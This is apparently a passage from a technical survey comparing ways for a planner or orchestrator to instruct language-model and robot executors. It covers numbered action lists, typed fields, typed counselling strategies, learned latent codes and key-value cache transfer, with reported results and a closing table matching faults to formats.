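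A closed list prevents invalid actions more reliably than a notation does. When the executor had to write out each click or keystroke in full, 34% of its actions were invalid, compared with 2% when it picked a numbered action from those available on the page. But Aghzal and colleagues found that when the executor was uncertain which action to take, it tended to pick from the list arbitrarily, so a valid action could still be wrong.

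### Text with typed fields

A typed field holds one kind of information, such as a number or an item from a list, where a program can find it. The slots for prices and names in a fixed sentence are the simplest example.

*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train an orchestrator, the Conductor, that directs larger language models through structured messages. For each problem, the Conductor writes three lists of equal length: the subtasks in plain text, the ID number of the worker assigned to each subtask, and the earlier results each worker should see.

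One problem is to count the "complete" subarrays in an array, meaning stretches with as many distinct values as the whole array. The Conductor instructed worker 2 to develop an algorithm and selected no earlier results for its prompt. It then instructed worker 0 to "Implement the algorithm described by the previous agent in Python" and selected all earlier results. A program called the workers in order and copied the selected results into their prompts.

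This makes the choice of worker unambiguous and prevents the Conductor from garbling an earlier result by paraphrasing it. Faults can still occur in the text and in the choice of what to include. If the list of earlier results for worker 0 had been empty, "the previous agent" would have referred to nothing. The first subtask also doesn't define "complete", so a worker without the original question would have to guess its meaning.

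The Conductor learns to use the format from its reward, which is 0 if the program can't read the lists, 0.5 if it can but the final answer is wrong, and 1 if the answer is right. The trained Conductor averaged 77.3% on seven tests, compared with 74.8% for GPT-5, its best worker. Nielsen and colleagues don't report a version that sends free text, so the fields may have contributed little to this lead.

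Worker numbers are also meaningful only for a particular set of workers. Nielsen and colleagues fine-tuned a version of the Conductor on random subsets of the workers so that it could adapt to those available. The Conductor can still lose most of its advantage when every executor changes, as the earlier comparison of orchestrators showed.

*AOrchestra* adds fields for the tools and the model to those for the instruction and the context. The program gives the sub-agent only the listed tools, so the sub-agent can't ignore this limit as it could one written in the instruction. The sub-agent's report is also divided into parts, typically a summary of the result, any files or references, and error messages.

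The usefulness of the context field depends on what the orchestrator selects for it. In the 50-task comparison described earlier, selected context led by only four or five tasks, a difference that could be due to chance.

The fields also make executors easier to swap, because they don't depend on how a sub-agent works internally. Two simple agent designs solved 20 and 24 of 70 computer terminal tasks alone, and 34 and 31 respectively as sub-agents under the same orchestrator. That gain includes everything the orchestrator contributed, not just the message format.

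### Typed strategies in counselling

The best evidence on typed instructions in dialogue comes from *Schema-Guided Response Generation using Multi-Frame Dialogue State for Motivational Interviewing Systems* (Zeng and Nakano, 2025). Motivational interviewing is a counselling style that helps people find their own reasons to change a habit. Before each reply in the paper's system, a prompted language model fills in a strategy that specifies an intent (such as "question" or "reflection"), the topics to focus on, and the kind of information to seek. GPT-4o then writes the reply.

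In a study, 192 participants each talked to one version of the system. Trained annotators classified each sentence of the replies, and the table gives the percentage in each category.

| System | Confronting or persuading | Questions and reflections |
|---|---|---|
| Typed strategy | 0.0 | 86.6 |
| Same system without the strategy | 13.7 | 46.1 |
| Strategies written as free-text rules | 5.8 | 42.4 |
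| Professional counsellors | 0.7 | 64.5 |

The fairest comparison is with the same system without a strategy, because the system with free-text rules also kept less detailed notes on the conversation. The fields clearly changed the executor's behaviour, but they may have made it too uniform. The system offered about one reflection per question, while the professionals offered about two.

Participants reported feeling most motivated after talking to a simpler system that had no explicit strategy and gave direct advice. Zeng and Nakano interpret this as a sign of overreliance on AI. Each participant had one session, so the study can't show which system would change habits.

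Fields can also contradict each other. The language model sometimes combined the intent to summarise with a request for new information. Zeng and Nakano's prompt specified which field the executor should follow in such cases. Code could also reject the combination before it reached the executor.

A bargaining agent could use the following message:

- action: propose a counter price
- price: 140
- limit without approval: 150
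- earlier offer from the seller: 160, if the buyer collects today
- finished when: the buyer has named the price

If the policy or a language model fills in 170 as the price, the program can reject the message. It can also check that the executor's reply contains 140. Neither check covers tone or whether this is a good moment to mention collection.

### LDPP: a menu learned from conversations

A learned code is a set of numbers that one model produces and another learns to act on. *Simulation-Free Hierarchical Latent Policy Planning for Proactive Dialogues* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2024) replaces the written menu with such codes. Its system, LDPP, learns them in three stages.

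1. An encoder reads each reply in a collection of recorded conversations and gives it a probability pₖ for each of 24 code vectors Zₖ. The strategy behind the reply is their weighted average, z = Σ pₖ · Zₖ. A small network, the P-Former, converts z into eight artificial tokens, which the language model reads along with the dialogue. Training adjusts the encoder, the codes and the P-Former until the frozen language model can reproduce the recorded reply.

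2. A planner learns to predict the encoder's probabilities from the dialogue before the reply. It learns only from turns that ChatGPT scored above a threshold.

3. Reinforcement learning on the recorded conversations gives each turn the weight exp(τ · [Q(h, z) − V(h)]). Here h is the dialogue so far, Q is the expected reward after strategy z, V is the usual expected reward, and τ sets how strongly the difference counts. Better-than-expected turns therefore have more influence on the planner, and a similar weighting improves the P-Former.

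LDPP doesn't need a simulated user for training, although He and colleagues tested it with one. With the small language model Qwen1.5-1.8B as executor, LDPP succeeded in 90% of 200 emotional-support cases. Plain prompting reached 61%, fine-tuning the language model 63%, and PPDPP with its written menu 56%. Without the third stage, LDPP reached only 62%.

PPDPP did worse here than having no planner, so this executor may have been poor at following written strategies. The P-Former learned to produce input that the executor could use, while PPDPP's sentences stayed fixed. A stronger executor would probably have less need for learned input. The artificial tokens also interfered with the replies. In a separate test, raising their number from 2 to 16 lowered the average final reward from 0.70 to 0.62.

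In human comparisons, annotators preferred LDPP to PPDPP overall in 68% of emotional-support dialogues and PPDPP in 10%. But LDPP often skipped questions and went straight to advice, and it lost to the fine-tuned model on identifying the person's problem (6% against 32%). With a written menu, a developer could see in the log that the policy rarely picked "question". With LDPP, the developer has to infer what each code does from the replies nearest to it, and a single turn can mix all 24 codes. The LDPP paper leaves explaining the codes to future work.

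Li, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions*, used codes at a much finer scale, training a policy to pick one of 128 codes before every token. The policy has far fewer options than the 152,000 tokens in the vocabulary, but a 200-token reply still takes 200 decisions. On average, the method scored 4% higher than reinforcement learning on the tokens themselves. The language model must first learn to respond to the codes, from data that included 14 million images and a billion tokens of accompanying text, and is then frozen during reinforcement learning.

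A learned menu can also be readable. In *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (2025), a language model writes strategies for a game of deception, and a program groups those with similar meanings. Each group becomes one action for the policy, and a developer can read the strategies in it.

With LDPP, a developer could read the replies under each code, write a sentence that describes them, and send the executor that sentence instead of the code. If the encoder gives the same code to the replies the executor then writes, the sentence has captured most of what the code did. Nobody in these studies tried this, but it would work with an executor that accepts only text.

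### Learned codes between robot layers

*From LLMs to Actions* describes an early robot system of this kind, Latent Codes as Bridges. Its upper layer is LLaVA, a language model that also accepts images as input. LLaVA writes an ordinary reply and adds a special token when the robot should act. The system passes the model's internal vector at that token to the movement controller as the goal.

Training first adjusts the language model while the controller stays frozen, so that the model produces vectors the controller can already use. One term in the training objective keeps each vector close to an encoding of the correct text instruction. The vectors therefore start close to the encoded instructions but can carry details that the text lacks.

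On CALVIN, which gives five instructions in a row, the controller completed an average of 1.42 instructions when it read reworded instructions directly and 1.78 when the language model sent it codes. The second setup changed the upper layer as well as the message, so the gain can't be credited to the codes alone. A closer comparison on a simulated tabletop included a LLaVA model fine-tuned to write the exact text commands the controller expected. This model did about as well as an oracle that supplied correct commands, and the codes did as well or slightly better. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training the upper layer for its controller.

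Later systems differ mainly in what the code represents. In *DIAL* (2026), the code is a prediction of the visual features of a future subgoal. *LeVERB* (2025) uses codes for whole-body movements of a humanoid robot and trains the two layers separately. *OpenHelix* (2025) calls the choice of code the most complex part of designing such systems.

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as a Distribution*, represent the plan as a range of possibilities, such as different objects to pick up or routes to take, so that a user can request one. Steering the plan raised the share of attempts that followed the request from 48% to 94%, while similar guidance applied directly to the robot's movements gave no reliable gain. An explicit plan helped most when it contained a decision the robot couldn't work out from what it saw. This agrees with the waypoint experiment, where a robot learned to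 ignore targets it could infer from the scene.

### What learned codes cost

Learned codes are harder to read than free text. A survey, *Large VLM-based Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), uses the lack of a readable intermediate output to distinguish these robot systems from ordinary hierarchical ones. Latent Codes as Bridges still writes a sentence beside each code, but the controller acts on the code. The sentence could be "I will move the blue cube" while the code sends the arm elsewhere. To detect such a mismatch, a developer would have to swap the codes while keeping the sentences the same.

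When the problem is conveying position, marks on the camera image are a more readable alternative. In *VP-VLA* (2026), the planner draws these marks, so a person can see the same target as the robot. The controller still needs training to use them.

Learned messages are also less portable than text. In both *ThinkAct* (2025) and *Fast-ThinkAct* (2026), the upper model is frozen while the action model is trained to use its codes, so a new action model would need the same training. LDPP's P-Former likewise produces tokens for one particular language model. A developer who replaced that model would need at least a new P-Former, and a model available only through a text API couldn't accept the tokens.

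As a model reads, it stores intermediate results in a key-value cache, and another model can sometimes use that cache instead of a text message. The models usually need a translator between their internal formats. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) reduced one such translator from 956 to 13 megabytes, and their method was 8.5 times faster than text when the models had different contexts.

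*See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) reports that translated caches beat text in 33 of 36 combinations of Qwen3 models and tasks where the receiver hadn't seen the sender's context. That method needs training to align the models. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) describes a method without this training, in which the receiver began its reply up to 12.2 times sooner than with text. *Swarm Telepathy* (2026) transfers caches between different model families.

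All of these methods need access to the models' internals, and a person can't read the messages. The methods save the most on long messages. A trained policy usually sends one short sentence, so they save little on the instruction itself. Long documents and reports are better candidates, provided the developer also keeps a text copy for the log.

### Matching the format to the fault

For most agents with a trained policy and a language-model executor, a fixed sentence with slots remains the best default. The developer can add preconditions in code, and typed fields for anything else a program can check. Learned codes make sense when the developer controls the weights of both layers and the behaviour is hard to put into words. These conditions are common for robots but rare in negotiation.

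| Fault | Format that addresses it | Price |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction omits a price, name or limit | Typed field | The policy or a program has to fill it correctly |
| The policy picks an action at the wrong time | Preconditions checked by code | The program has to track the relevant facts |
| The orchestrator garbles an earlier result | Reference to the stored result, as in the Conductor | The orchestrator can still pick the wrong result |
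| The executor uses a tool it shouldn't | Tool list enforced by the program, as in *AOrchestra* | A list that is too short blocks useful work |
| The executor invents invalid actions | Numbered list of valid actions | An unsure executor may pick one arbitrarily |
| The plan has too many steps | PDDL-style plan | The notation can still omit requirements |
| Words don't identify a position | Points, or marks on the image | The executor has to learn to read them |
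| The behaviour has no good description | Learned code | Unreadable messages and new training for each executor |
| Long text messages take too long | Cache transfer | Access to both models' internals and an unreadable message |
| The executor can't do the work | None of these | A better executor, or training for the current one |
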